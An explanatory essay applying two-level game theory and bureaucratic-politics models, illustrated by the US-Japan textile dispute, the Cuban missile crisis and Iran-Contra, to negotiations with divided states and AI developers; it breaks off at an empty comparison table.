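# Negotiating with Divided Governments and AI Developers

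## Why a government or company is not a single negotiator

In a negotiation, a state or company is divided when its members disagree about what to concede and have different powers over the result. Diplomats face such divisions in talks on trade, arms and territory. Governments, independent testers, employees and investors face them when they want something from the companies that build advanced AI systems. The *outside party* is the government, organisation or group that wants an agreement or a change of conduct, and the *counterpart* is the state or company on the other side. A *faction* is a group inside the counterpart, with or without a name or leader, that has its own aims and some means of advancing them.

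The textile dispute between the United States and Japan is a clear example. In November 1969 Japan's prime minister, Eisaku Sato, was about to meet President Richard Nixon. Sato wanted the United States to return Okinawa, which American forces had held since 1945. Nixon, who had campaigned on a promise to limit textile imports, wanted Japan to hold its exports down. The U.S. State Department's *Briefing Paper Prepared for President Nixon* describes a bargain that aides had arranged beforehand, under which the two governments would agree on limits by about the end of the year and Sato would hold himself "personally responsible" for achieving this.

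The year ended without an agreement. The Japan Times' *Sato eyed secret talks to resolve U.S. textiles row* (2011) reports that by March 1970 Sato was telling a diplomat at the Washington embassy to seek a secret meeting with Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, and find "a way of sneaking off behind the scenes". An editors' note to the *Memorandum From Secretary of State Rogers to President Nixon*, of December 1970, mentions public demonstrations by the Japanese textile industry against its own government's concessions. In March 1971 the industry's association, the Japan Textile Federation, announced its own export limits, which fell well short of what Washington wanted. Sato told the American ambassador that the industry had acted without his approval and had undermined his government's position, according to a note in the U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Department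 of State to the Embassy in Japan*. The two governments did not settle the matter until October 1971.

Sato's own account does not settle whether he was unable to keep his promise or merely unwilling, because a leader who has broken a promise has good reason to blame somebody else. According to Zeiler's *U.S. Foreign Economic Policy and Relations with Japan, 1969-1976*, a historian's survey of the period, the senior State Department official U. Alexis Johnson did not doubt Sato's sincerity but never discovered why he had made pledges he could not keep. The American side was also divided. In Zeiler's account, the Commerce Department pressed for tough limits, while the State Department, the National Security Council staff and the trade representative's office worried about the alliance and about free trade. Nixon stood between them and leaned towards protection for electoral reasons. Wilbur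 Mills, a Democratic congressman with great influence over trade law, held separate talks with the Japanese.

### The unitary view and the coalition view

Anyone who says "Japan broke its promise" is using what political scientists call the unitary view. Allison (1968) gave the standard description, which he called Model I, in *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*. The analyst assumes that a nation has one set of goals, one list of perceived options and one estimate of each option's consequences, and that it picks the option that best serves its goals. The analyst then explains an action by finding the goal that made it reasonable. Allison regarded this as a useful shorthand. Analysts can't follow every official in a foreign capital, and they don't need to for many purposes.

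Allison's alternative, Model III or bureaucratic politics, is the classic version of the coalition view. It explains what a government does as the result of bargaining among officials with different jobs, unequal power and different priorities. A separate Model II explains it by the standing routines of large organisations. Allison compared Model III to chess. An observer who sees only the moves on a screen will assume that one player is trying to win. After several games, he may notice that a black rook's move lost black a knight and gained black nothing, except that the rook became the chief guardian of its side of the board. He might then suspect that several players share the pieces.

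Model III describes features of internal bargaining that an outside party can look for. People's jobs shape their opinions, or as Allison put it, "where you stand depends on where you sit". When American officials argued over the B-36 bomber, nobody was surprised that an admiral called it a bad gamble and the Secretary of the Air Force praised it. In this account, a person's power comes from the advantages of the job (formal authority, expertise, institutional backing), from skill and will in using them, and from what other people believe about both. Bargaining also follows "circuits", regular procedures for each type of issue that determine who takes part, when they enter, and whose subordinates do the work afterwards. The result may be one that no participant intended, because different parts of it came from separate bargains.

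Top decision-makers were not unified in half of the international crises that Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing studied for *Conflict Among Nations* (1977), as Putnam (1988) reports in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*. Snyder and Diesing had begun from the conventional assumption that states are unitary. They concluded that knowing about the bargaining inside each government significantly improves predictions of the outcome, especially predictions of the least that each side will accept. In a crisis, a few people decide under a common threat. Talks on trade or regulation involve more ministries and more private interests, so division may well be more common in ordinary negotiations, though the study cannot establish that. Putnam himself thought that central decision-makers disagree on nearly all important issues, and he proposed referring to the state as "they" rather than "it".

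The coalition view has serious critics. In *Rethinking Allison's Models*, Bendor and Hammond (1992) examined the internal logic of all three models and concluded that they need substantial reformulation. Barton Bernstein reviewed the 1999 edition of the book that grew out of Allison's paper. In *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, he contended that the book fails to explain the missile crisis and leaves some of the first edition's conceptual problems unresolved. Allison himself called his third model only a tentative formalisation. The model works better as a list of things to find out about a counterpart than as a theory for predicting its behaviour.

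A government divided on one issue may be united on another. The Nixon administration quarrelled over textiles, but the political scientist Joanne Gowa, whose work Zeiler summarises, found no power struggle over its August 1971 decision to stop converting dollars into gold. She found a consensus that control of the domestic economy mattered more than the international monetary system. Other scholars dispute parts of this. If Gowa is right, division depends on the issue as much as on the country, and an outside party has to check for it each time.

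If Japan is seen as a single negotiator in the textile dispute, it cheated and the remedy was more pressure, but if its government is seen as a coalition, that pressure fell on Sato, who favoured the deal. Secretary of State Rogers warned Nixon in December 1970 that the dispute might weaken Sato until he could no longer determine his successor. By September 1971 officials were considering formal import quotas, and the CIA's *Political Impact on Basic US-Japan Relationship of Imposing Quotas on Japanese Textiles* discussed Sato's chances against his rivals in the ruling party. It warned that defeat over China's seat at the United Nations, or stern economic pressure from abroad, might bring him down. Fehrs (2008), in a doctoral dissertation on military challenges, argues that divided governments also have difficulty signalling their intentions and acting decisively. An outsider who assumes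 such a government is united may mistake confusion for bad faith.

Most of this literature concerns states, but Putnam framed his argument for negotiators who represent any two organisations, including labour and management. It is therefore reasonable to extend it to companies, with some adjustment. A chief executive usually has more authority over staff than a prime minister has over a private industry, but employees can resign far more easily than a ministry can leave a government.

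### Four powers

A faction may hold any of four powers over an agreement. It may be able to commit the organisation, or to block the agreement or its execution by refusing. It may have to carry the agreement out, or it may supply the facts and estimates on which the others rely. Different people often hold these powers.

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 shows the difference between the power to decide and the power to inform. President John F. Kennedy and a small group of advisers, the ExCom, had the power to decide how the United States would respond to Soviet missiles in Cuba. Most of the group, including Kennedy, at first favoured a limited air strike on the missile sites. The Air Force had the power to inform, and its planners drew up a plan for as many as five hundred sorties against airfields and storage depots as well as missiles. On 21 October General Walter Sweeney told Kennedy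 that he could guarantee no more than ninety per cent success for a limited strike. According to Allison, this estimate was not based on careful study. The planners had ruled out the smaller option because their files listed the missiles as "mobile". Civilian experts later worked out that moving and reassembling the missiles would take six days, and the limited strike became an option again, but by then Kennedy had chosen a naval blockade. Moral objections to a surprise attack had also counted against the strike.

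Kennedy depended on the Navy to carry out the blockade. He ordered the line of ships closer to Cuba to give the Soviet leadership more time to think, and published accounts say the Navy complied. Allison compared those accounts with the recorded position of the first boarding and concluded that the destroyers had stayed on the Navy's original arc, 500 miles out. He admitted that his version was somewhat speculative. The spy flights over Cuba are firmer evidence of how hard it can be to get a decision carried out. On 4 October, officials decided to send an aircraft over the west of the island, where they suspected missiles. The successful flight took place on 14 October, and for much of the time in between, the Air Force and the CIA argued over whose pilots should fly it.

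Allison observed that a leader often has to keep a decision vague to win support from people with different reasons for agreeing. But the leader also needs the decision to be clear enough to make reluctant subordinates obey. If an agreement passed because each faction read it differently, every faction will have room to delay carrying it out.

A *veto player* is a person or body whose refusal is enough to stop an agreement or its execution. Some veto players have a formal vote, such as the United States Senate, which must approve treaties by a two-thirds majority. Others have no vote, such as the labour unions in Putnam's example, which withhold their cooperation from an austerity programme after a debtor country's government has agreed to it with the International Monetary Fund. Each veto player can narrow the range of terms that will pass, which Putnam calls a side's *win-set*, but cannot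 widen it.

The table gives the usual arrangement. Constitutions, company charters and personalities all alter it.

| Centre of power | Powers it typically holds | How it uses them |
|---|---|---|
| **In a state** | | |
| Leader | Decide, block | Makes or refuses the commitment; relies on others to execute it |
| Ministries | Carry out, inform; sometimes block | Draft the terms, write the rules, issue or delay permits |
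| Military | Carry out, inform; in some states block | Estimates what is feasible and runs operations |
| Security services | Inform; carry out secret tasks | Report on the other side's aims and compliance |
| Legislature | Block; decide on laws and money | Approves treaties, passes or withholds legislation and funds |
| **In an AI developer** | | |
| Chief executive | Decide | Commits the company and sets its priorities |
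| Board | Block; decide who is chief executive | Can overrule or dismiss the person who made the promise |
| Safety staff | Inform; block where company rules allow it | Test models and advise on whether to release them |
| Research staff | Carry out, inform; block by leaving together | Build the models and make any technical change |
| Commercial staff | Carry out, inform | Handle customers, prices and launch dates |
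| Investors | Block, sometimes by contract | Withhold money or use shareholder rights |
| Cloud suppliers | Carry out, block | Provide or limit the computing power that models need |

No row of the table contains all four powers in full, and a formal power may be weaker than it looks. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 but reinstated him within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave.

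Suppose a government and an AI developer agree that outside testers may examine each new model for a month before its release. The chief executive signs, but the government also needs cooperation from the company's board, investors and staff. The board could reverse the decision, and investors might object to delaying sales by a month. Research staff have to set up the access and choose which version of the model the testers receive. Safety staff know where the model has already done badly, and so where the testers should look. If the researchers hand over a weaker version, or the safety staff don't share what they know, the agreement fails even though nobody has refused it.

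### Channels, and what to ask of a faction

Outside parties reach these people through several channels. The *front channel* is the acknowledged, official negotiation. A *back channel* is a secret negotiation that runs alongside the front channel or replaces it. In *transgovernmental contact*, agencies of different governments deal with each other directly, without close control by the governments' leaders, as when two regulators compare methods. *Track 2* dialogue is between unofficial participants, often academics or retired officials. *Track 1.5* dialogue also includes serving officials who attend in a private capacity.

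The textile bargain combined official talks in Geneva with a confidential channel. According to the U.S. State Department paper, if the Geneva talks failed, Prime Minister Sato would ask for a recess, and confidential talks elsewhere would reach an agreement that the negotiators would take back to Geneva. Kissinger had already passed American terms to Sato through Kei Wakaizumi, a scholar of international politics. Although Wakaizumi was a scholar, this was not Track 2 dialogue, because he was acting as Sato's emissary.

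The outside party should base its request on the faction's power. It may want *information* about who objects, how strongly, and what is technically possible. People with the power to inform also have their own interests, as the Air Force did, so a second source is worth seeking. The outside party may also want *consent*, which only those who decide and those who can veto can give. Or it may want a friendly faction to put *pressure on others* inside the counterpart. Insiders can also ask for outside pressure themselves. Putnam found that before the Bonn economic summit of 1978, American negotiators occasionally invited foreign governments to press Washington harder to reduce its oil imports.

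Finally, the outside party may want *faithful execution*, which often depends on people far from the negotiating table. Nixon had Sato's consent from 1969. But in his March 1971 letter, reproduced in the U.S. State Department telegram, Nixon saw no way forward unless the Japan Textile Federation, with the government's cooperation, ran its export limits in a way that met American needs. The Federation had not promised him that it would.

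## How internal approval limits what can be agreed

Prime Minister Sato had to bargain over textiles at home as well as with Nixon. Putnam called this kind of situation a two-level game, in which a leader negotiates with foreign governments at one table and with party figures, agencies, interest groups and the leader's own advisers at the other. A move that makes sense at one table may be a mistake at the other. Raising energy prices, for instance, may satisfy foreign governments and infuriate voters. The leader can describe the policy differently at each table, but must still choose whether to raise prices. Robert Strauss, who represented the United States in the Tokyo Round of trade talks in the 1970s, recalled that he spent as much time negotiating with American industry, labour and Congress as with foreign governments.

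### From tentative deal to approval

Putnam divided negotiation into two stages. At Level I, negotiators for two organisations reach a tentative agreement. At Level II, each organisation separately discusses whether to accept it. He used *ratification* to mean any internal decision, formal or informal, needed to endorse or carry out an agreement. Ratification need not be democratic. In 1930, for example, the prevailing reading of Japan's constitution gave the military a special role in approving the London Naval Treaty.

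In practice, negotiation and internal approval overlap. Leaders consult people at home before the talks begin, and talks can end without a vote if negotiators expect a deal to be rejected. The American and Iranian governments both seem to have favoured exchanging arms for hostages in the 1980s, but their negotiations collapsed once they became public.

Both sides must approve the same text, so an amendment by one side counts as a rejection unless the other agrees to it. People at home are therefore choosing between the agreement and no agreement, even if they can imagine a better one. Each side's win-set is the set of terms that would pass this yes-or-no decision. A deal is possible only where the two win-sets overlap, which is more likely when they are larger. Before the Falklands war of 1982, British and Argentine negotiators reached several tentative agreements, but these were rejected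 in one capital or the other for domestic reasons.

Even if both sides could approve a deal, a leader who dislikes it can block it. Putnam cites evidence that perhaps 80 per cent of the American public and of the Senate in 1919 would have accepted the Versailles Treaty with certain reservations, and that Britain and France could have lived with those reservations. President Woodrow Wilson refused them, and the United States never ratified the treaty. A leader may also reject a deal that would pass if it would depend on supporters outside the leader's usual coalition. In 1978, asking the United States to deploy neutron bombs in West Germany was nearly impossible for the governing Social Democrats, though a Christian Democratic government might have been able to do it.

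### What makes a win-set larger or smaller

People who would lose little if the talks failed can demand more, so a win-set shrinks when they dominate. Putnam gave the example of a strike vote, where families with two wages can hold out longer than families with one. He expected large, self-sufficient countries such as the United States to make fewer agreements than small trading countries, and to drive harder bargains when they do.

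The win-set also depends on who takes part. An industry that expects heavy losses from a trade agreement will fight it, while the many consumers who would each gain a little may stay out of the argument. Publicity can bring in groups that don't much mind if the talks fail, as seems to have happened with the Panama Canal treaty in the 1970s. Putnam thought this was one reason diplomats value secrecy. Wilson instead sought publicity in 1919, touring the country to rally support for the Versailles Treaty, but the Senate still rejected it.

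Approval rules set how much support an agreement needs. A two-thirds majority almost always leaves a smaller win-set than a simple majority does. The rules can also affect whether foreigners will negotiate at all. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks in the 1960s, American negotiators agreed to abolish the American Selling Price, a method of valuing some imports for customs duty, but Congress refused to approve the change. In a 1974 trade act, Congress guaranteed that it would vote on the next agreement as a whole. The act also set up committees of business representatives so that interest groups could see how their demands would affect the talks.

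Finally, a negotiator can enlarge the win-set with *side payments*, which are benefits given in exchange for support. President Jimmy Carter's staff offered public works projects and other inducements to senators wavering over the Panama Canal treaty. A side payment is worth making only if it changes somebody's decision. A trade concession that helps a senator who already favours free trade wins no extra vote, however much it benefits the country. *The Ratification Premium*, which combines a formal model with historical cases, argues that dovish presidents can use deals with other elites to escape domestic constraints.

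### Promises that a leader cannot keep

A leader may break an agreement because doing so benefits them, which Putnam called *voluntary defection*. *Involuntary defection* is breaking a promise because others on one's own side refuse to approve it or carry it out. The threat of punishment may prevent voluntary defection, but it does little to prevent involuntary defection unless it also sways the people who are refusing. Between 1985 and 1987, for example, German officials were reluctant to coordinate economic policy with the United States because they doubted that President Ronald Reagan, however sincere, could get a promised deficit cut through the American political system.

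As with Sato's textile promise, it can be hard to tell whether a leader chose to break a promise or others stopped him from keeping it. The next section covers ways to check a leader's claim that others stopped him.

Putnam remarked in a footnote that if negotiators knew exactly what each side would approve, they would never submit an agreement that was going to fail. *When and How Do Domestic Constraints Matter?* (Iida 1993) turned this into a formal model. In this model, two governments that are unsure of each other's preferences can still get their agreement ratified if each knows its own domestic actors well, but ratification may fail when information about those actors is incomplete. Using a second model, Iida (1996) found in *Involuntary Defection in Two-Level Games* that polling domestic actors before the negotiations can tighten the constraints on their own negotiator, because people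 who know that their answers will influence the talks have a reason to vote strategically.

If an outside party thinks that its counterpart's parliament may not ratify an agreement, it will also ask for more in return, because the agreement is worth less to it. Putnam noted that it may even pretend to have such doubts to get a better offer.

### An invented example: inspection days

Suppose country A wants to inspect research sites in country B and will not sign an agreement that allows fewer than 40 inspection days a year. In B, the leader would accept up to 70 days, the regulator up to 60 and the military up to 30.

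If only the leader's approval counts, A and B can agree on anything from 40 to 70 days. If the regulator must also agree, the range is 40 to 60. If the military can refuse as well, B's limit falls to 30 and there is no deal, because A's minimum is 40. B's limit is always that of its least willing veto player, so persuading the leader to accept 90 days instead of 70 would not make a deal possible.

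Now suppose someone compensates the military, perhaps by paying for secure storage to keep unrelated secrets from inspectors, and this raises its limit to 45. Any number from 40 to 45 will then pass. The regulator's limit of 60 does not affect this range, so compensating the regulator too would be a waste.

A could instead bypass the military. It might sign with the leader and the regulator for 55 days and hope that the military obeys. Suppose that this agreement has a 50 per cent chance of execution, while an agreement for 42 days that includes the military has a 90 per cent chance. Count A's gain as the number of days above 40, so that the first deal is worth 15 if B carries it out and the second is worth 2. If a deal fails, A suffers a loss *c*, measured in the same units. The loss might include embarrassment at home and months without inspections. The average result of each choice is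 then:

- Bypassing the military: 0.5 × 15 − 0.5 × *c* = 7.5 − 0.5*c*
- Including the military: 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × *c* = 1.8 − 0.1*c*

Bypassing is better when 7.5 − 0.5*c* is greater than 1.8 − 0.1*c*. That simplifies to 5.7 > 0.4*c*, or *c* < 14.25.

| Loss if the deal fails (*c*) | Bypassing the military | Including the military |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.5 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 5.0 | 1.3 |
| 14.25 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
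| 17 | −1.0 | 0.1 |
| 20 | −2.5 | −0.2 |

With these numbers, A should bypass the military unless a failed deal would hurt it almost as much as a successful 55-day deal would help. If *c* is above 18, both choices are worse for A than signing nothing, assuming A loses nothing by not signing.

The threshold is sensitive to small changes in the assumptions. It falls to 8.4 if the chance that the military obeys is 40 per cent instead of 50, and rises to 24 if the chance is 60 per cent. No intelligence service could estimate such a chance to within ten percentage points with much confidence. The threshold also falls, to 7.5, if A can get 45 days instead of 42 while including the military.

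How A's gain is counted matters even more. Measuring from 40 assumes that a 40-day agreement is worth no more to A than no agreement. But A's government might insist on 40 days because its own parliament demands them, and still find the first 40 very useful. If A values every day equally, bypassing the military yields 27.5 − 0.5*c* and including it yields 37.8 − 0.1*c*, so including it is better whatever the loss from failure. A negotiator has to know why 40 is the minimum before using the formula.

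The example leaves out the cost of the compensation and who pays it. It also treats execution as all or nothing, although the military might allow 20 days and obstruct the rest. It doesn't consider that an angry military might weaken B's leader or block the next agreement. It also omits elections. *Re-election and Renegotiation* models talks in which one government may lose office and its successor may renegotiate from whatever the first one signed. In that model, the prospect of a change of government can help the talks or make them fail. Finally, the example omits bargaining within B over who benefits, which *Group Bargaining* (Yoo and Sethi, 2024) treats as affecting a group's power against outsiders.

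### Does a constrained negotiator get more?

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1960, in a passage that Putnam quotes, that a negotiator's power "often rests on a manifest inability to make concessions". In the inspection example, suppose that only the leader and the regulator have to approve, so the range is 40 to 60 days. If B's parliament then passes a law that caps inspections at 50 days, the range narrows to 40 to 50, and B gains because A can no longer hope for 55. But if the cap is 35, no deal is possible. Schelling recognised this risk of deadlock.

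Negotiators do use the need for approval at home to seek better terms. During the Panama Canal talks, the American secretary of state repeatedly warned the Panamanians that at least sixty-seven senators would have to accept the treaty. In 1954 a weak Italian government told negotiators over Trieste that it might lose the next election unless it gained something there. The British negotiator recalled that this argument almost always worked. Putnam concluded that a leader who is strong at home may be weaker abroad, because a dictator's envoy, for example, cannot easily claim that his parliament would never allow a concession.

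The formal models support a much narrower claim. *Strategic Ratification* (Humphreys) points out that a small win-set rules out some bad outcomes for the negotiator but may rule out good ones too. In Iida's 1993 model, domestic constraints may or may not add bargaining power. *International Bargaining with Two-Sided Domestic Constraints* (Tarar 2001) models talks in which both negotiators need approval at home. If one faces a high constraint and the other only a low or medium one, the more constrained negotiator gets a better deal than if neither were constrained, and the other gets a worse one. But if the sides lack information about each other, the result can be the reverse of what Schelling predicted. Delay can also leave both sides worse off than if neither were constrained.

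Divided government, the best-known case of domestic constraint, usually means that one party holds the executive and another the legislature. *Democratic Politics and International Trade Negotiations* (Milner and Rosendorff, 1997) models a president or prime minister who wants a trade agreement and a legislature that wants more protection for domestic industry. Without elections, greater division leads to a more protectionist agreement, and the executive can use the legislature to extract concessions from abroad only if the legislature is not too hawkish. In the version with an election, the executive cannot predict exactly what the legislature will want. Greater division then makes ratification more likely to fail and reduces the executive's influence over the foreign country. This result is a serious problem for Schelling's argument, because real executives are often unsure what their legislatures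 will accept.

A hawkish reputation is not a reliable advantage either. *In the Shadow of Elections* (2023) presents a model in which voters judge candidates by what they expect those candidates to do next. In that model, hawkish leaders may turn down agreements that would benefit both countries, and in extreme cases they accept worse terms than doves would.

Most of these models assume that domestic actors simply compare an offer with the status quo, but some actors may think further ahead. Putnam suggested that Senator Henry Cabot Lodge may have opposed the Versailles Treaty in 1919 because he hoped for a better version that other countries would still accept. In Humphreys's model of this possibility, two negotiators take turns making offers, and a third person must ratify any agreement. Even if the ratifier prefers every possible agreement to none, she can reject one and wait for the next.

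In most versions of this model Schelling was right, and the negotiator whose offers the ratifier prefers gets more. The exception is when the negotiators are very impatient and the issue is hard to split. Humphreys gives an example with two issues. The negotiators disagree on the first but want the same thing on the second, where the ratifier wants something else. To win her over, one negotiator gives way on the second issue, which does him little harm but harms the other negotiator a lot. The negotiators score about 9.7 and 8.3 on Humphreys's scale, down from 10 and 9 without the ratifier, so the need for approval hurts both.

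There is also some evidence from real negotiations. Meunier and her co-authors attribute the European Union's frequent successes in trade talks with the United States to the bargaining power that its unusual institutions give its negotiators. Schelling's argument should work in this sort of case because the EU's rules are public and long-standing, so American negotiators have little reason to suspect a trick.

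Mo (1995), in *Domestic Institutions and International Bargaining*, asked when a negotiator would deliberately constrain himself by giving somebody at home a veto. He will not do so if the foreign country is unsure what he wants and the person who would receive the veto has very different aims, because that person might block agreements the negotiator would have liked.

*Double-Edged Diplomacy* (Evans, Jacobson and Putnam, 1993) collects eleven studies of negotiations on subjects including arms, trade, human rights and lending by the International Monetary Fund. According to the book, agreements that fit a domestic agenda can still fail when negotiators ignore important groups at home. A leader who plans to use those groups as an excuse abroad therefore risks having them reject the agreement he wants.

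The most direct evidence on deliberately tied hands concerns threats of war. Reiter's *Untied Hands* (2025) argues that states prefer to keep the freedom to back down rather than tie their hands to make threats more credible. According to a summary from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), alliance treaties typically leave the signatories room to stay out of a war. This evidence applies only partly to ratification, because an unwanted war does far more harm than a failed trade agreement and so gives leaders a stronger reason to stay flexible. Even so, an outside party should be more ready to believe in a constraint that existed before the talks than in one that the other side has just created.

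### When division prevents a deal and when it helps

The effect of division depends on whether people inside the counterpart want opposite things or want the same thing with different degrees of stubbornness. In the Panama Canal talks, no American faction was likely to complain that the treaty gave Panama too little. Americans disagreed mainly about how far to push before the talks collapsed. Putnam called this a homogeneous issue. On such an issue, a hawkish group threatens to reject the deal, and the outside party is unlikely to find allies among the hawks' domestic opponents, who also want good terms for their own side. Inspection days in the invented example are similar. Nobody in B wants more inspections for their own sake, so A has to compensate the military, pressure it or work around it.

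On a heterogeneous issue, some people inside the counterpart want what the outside party is asking for. German unions, for example, may welcome foreign pressure on their government to spend more. Putnam attributed the success of the 1978 Bonn economic summit to alliances of this kind.

Putnam showed with a calculation how such a division can make a deal easier. Imagine a legislature of 100 members that may approve treaty X, treaty Y or neither. Forty-five members would accept only X, 45 would accept only Y, and 10 would accept either, so each treaty can pass with 55 votes. If instead 90 members would accept only X and 10 would accept either, X passes unanimously but Y gets only 10 votes. A foreign government that wants Y can therefore get it only from the divided legislature. The calculation assumes that the 10 flexible members prefer either treaty to none and do not hold out for the one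 they like more.

Internal division can also help an outside party when a veto player cares about a separate issue. In Humphreys's model, a negotiator does better when the other side's ratifier disagrees with both negotiators on an issue where the two of them agree. The negotiator can then win the ratifier's approval by conceding on that issue instead of conceding more on the disputed one. A ratifier who is more extreme on the disputed issue itself has the opposite effect, strengthening the negotiator on the ratifier's own side.

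An agreement is least likely when many groups want different things and each can block it. Mansfield, Milner and Pevehouse, who studied trade agreements, note that earlier research found that leaders had difficulty making international agreements in these conditions, and that much of this research focused on divided government. Agencies can have the same effect before any vote. When the United States prepared for the Law of the Sea negotiations, the Defense Department cared most about sea lanes and the Interior Department about seabed mining. Putnam warned that if each group sets its country's position on the issue it cares about most, other countries will almost certainly find the resulting package unacceptable. To avoid this, someone has to be able to trade one department's demands against another's.

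An outside party can use these distinctions only if it understands the other side's internal politics, and governments have a poor record at that. In the crises that Snyder and Diesing studied, decision-makers only occasionally tried to assess their opponent's internal divisions, and usually did it badly. Putnam found much the same among allies. Before the Bonn summit, most American officials did not realise that the German chancellor privately wanted the policy they were pressing him to adopt.

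## Finding out who can decide, block or deliver

In the inspection example, country A knew that B's military would accept at most 30 days a year. A real negotiator has to find this out, and the safer way to start is by listing what must happen for the deal to work. Negotiators usually start instead with reputations, such as that the defence minister is a hawk or the leader's chief of staff is friendly. The list identifies people with no reputation abroad, such as the officer who controls a gate, and may show that a famous hawk has no say.

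### From the deal to the people

The first step is to list every approval and action that the agreement needs, up to the last one that matters to the outside party. For 42 days of inspections, B's leader must sign and its parliament may have to pass a law. Officials must then issue visas, pay for the military's secure storage and open each site on the scheduled day.

The second step is to name whoever controls each item. In *Engaging with armed groups*, a guide for mediators, Whitfield (2010) suggests asking who commands whom, who pays for the group, whether a foreign state supports or controls it, and how field commanders relate to leaders in exile. She also asks whether the people in the talks have authority, or at least report directly to those who do. Most of these questions also apply to a ministry or a company. The negotiator won't be able to name someone for every item, and should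 leave those items blank rather than fill in the most prominent person available.

The third step is to infer what each person wants, mainly from choices that meant giving something up. Suppose B's military has asked for money to fence off two of its nine research sites. Its objection to inspections may concern only those two, and A could offer to inspect them last. Appointments indicate whom a leader trusts, although a leader may also give a job to a faction to make up for its losing an argument. Past votes help where they exist. An official who resigned over the last inspection agreement probably meant his objections. All this evidence can become outdated, and a budget may reflect a dispute that ended two years ago.

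Public speeches are weaker evidence because they are easy to make and address several audiences at once. Hardliners and secret dealmakers both have reasons to denounce the enemy. In December 1985, for instance, the Reagan administration completed a study that vowed total war on terrorism. It was also pressing its allies not to sell arms to Iran while helping to send arms there itself, so an Iranian analyst who relied on American speeches would have misread the policy. Public demands can be just as misleading. The Free Aceh Movement, which fought the Indonesian government for independence, dropped that demand during talks in 2005, as Whitfield recounts.

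The fourth step is to write down what each theory about the counterpart predicts, before the evidence comes in. The last step is to run a small test and revise.

The choice of test matters, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose A thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a friendly official in B speaks for B's leader, and the official says that the leader wants a deal. A true envoy would say this nine times in ten, but a freelancer would say it eight times in ten. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by the ratio of those two chances, so A's estimate rises only to about 33 per cent.

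Suppose that A instead asks the official to get one inspector into a named site on Thursday. A true envoy could arrange this seven times in ten and a freelancer once in ten. Success would raise A's estimate from 30 to 75 per cent, and failure would lower it to 12.5 per cent. But if a freelancer could bribe a guard and succeed five times in ten, success would raise the estimate only to 37.5 per cent, so A needs a test that a freelancer would probably fail.

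Testing also carries risks. Whitfield warns that contact with an armed group can set off internal debates that strengthen its hardliners or split the group. A genuine envoy may resent being tested, or be unable to pass the test without exposing himself.

### The American search for Iranian moderates

American officials skipped most of these steps in 1985 and 1986, when they sent weapons to Iran hoping to free American hostages and build a relationship with moderates in Tehran. The Tower Commission (1987), a three-member board that President Reagan appointed to review the affair, reconstructed much of what happened.

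Kidnappers had seized seven Americans in Beirut since March 1984. American intelligence suggested that Hezbollah, a Lebanese Shiite group with links to Iran's government, held most or all of them. Iran was at war with Iraq and badly wanted American missiles, but an embargo prevented it from buying them. In July 1985 David Kimche, a senior Israeli diplomat, told Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, that Iranian officials were interested in political talks. A well-connected intermediary would handle the contact. By August the proposal was to send Iran 100 TOW anti-tank missiles to establish good faith and free all the hostages.

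The intermediary was Manucher Ghorbanifar, an Iranian businessman. He had written a memo that divided Iranian politics into radicals and two groups of moderates, all working under the supreme leader, Ayatollah Khomeini. A Saudi financier forwarded the memo to McFarlane, so the Americans got part of their understanding of the factions from Ghorbanifar, who would make money if they acted on it.

The CIA had given up trying to recruit Ghorbanifar in September 1980 because it judged him neither reliable nor trustworthy. He later failed lie-detector tests, and the agency issued a "burn notice" on him, according to the National Security Archive's *CIA Finally Answers a 20-Year-Old FOIA Request* (2009), which quotes a government cable calling him a "talented fabricator". In November 1984 he had proposed a cash ransom for the hostages, with himself as middleman. McFarlane apparently knew none of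 this when Kimche approached him.

American officials instead accepted Israel's assurances that Ghorbanifar was genuine and that Israel had long been talking to senior Iranians. Israel had its own interests in the sales. It wanted to export arms and strengthen Iran against Iraq, and some Israelis hoped to distance Washington from the Arab world. The Tower Commission thought CIA director William Casey should have taken the lead in checking Israel's assumptions and pressed for an early review of the reliance on Ghorbanifar.

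Israel delivered 100 TOWs on 30 August and 408 more on 14 September. The next day the captors released one hostage, the Reverend Benjamin Weir. His release was evidence that somebody on the Iranian side could influence the captors, but it did not identify that person or show that he was a moderate. In November Iran received 18 HAWK anti-aircraft missiles, but the captors released no hostages.

Reagan's advisers then tried twice to impose some discipline. In December McFarlane, who had just resigned but still acted as an envoy, told Ghorbanifar in London that the United States wanted the hostages freed and would welcome better relations, but was offering no arms. According to a memo by Oliver North, the National Security Council officer who later ran the operation, Ghorbanifar refused to pass the message on because it would endanger the hostages. Within days North was proposing that the United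 States sell arms directly.

Under the plan that Reagan approved in January 1986, deliveries would stop if the captors had not freed all the hostages after the first 1,000 TOW missiles. The missiles arrived in February and the captors freed no one, but the Americans began preparing the next delivery.

### Tehran, a new channel and exposure

McFarlane flew to Tehran on 25 May 1986 with one pallet of HAWK spare parts. The congressional investigators' report *Iran-Contra Affair* (1987) describes the visit in detail. McFarlane expected to meet the president, the prime minister and the speaker of parliament, Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani. He waited at the airport for more than an hour before Ghorbanifar and a lower-ranking Iranian official arrived. The most senior person he dealt with, a foreign affairs adviser to Rafsanjani, first appeared late on the second evening.

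McFarlane thought the captors would free all the hostages before Iran received the other eleven pallets, while the Iranians expected to receive all the parts before negotiating about the hostages. When McFarlane explained his version, Rafsanjani's adviser became agitated and asked who had agreed to it. George Cave, a retired CIA officer in the delegation, concluded that Ghorbanifar had given "each side a different picture of the structure of the deal".

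The American side added to the confusion Ghorbanifar caused. The Tower Commission found evidence that North and Cave had known since mid-April that Iran would produce only one hostage unless all the parts arrived with the delegation. McFarlane may not have known this. He turned down an offer of two hostages immediately and two more after delivery, although it was better than North and Cave had reason to expect.

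A preliminary meeting might have exposed the problem. Cave wanted to go to Tehran with North first, and two others in the operation also favoured a preliminary meeting. John Poindexter, McFarlane's successor as national security adviser, considered it too dangerous, but he then sent McFarlane, who knew many of the United States' most sensitive secrets.

The table compares three theories about the Ghorbanifar channel with what the Americans could have observed by the end of May.

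| Event | Prediction if moderates seeking better relations were behind it | Prediction if leaders seeking weapons were behind it | Prediction if Ghorbanifar mainly served himself | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
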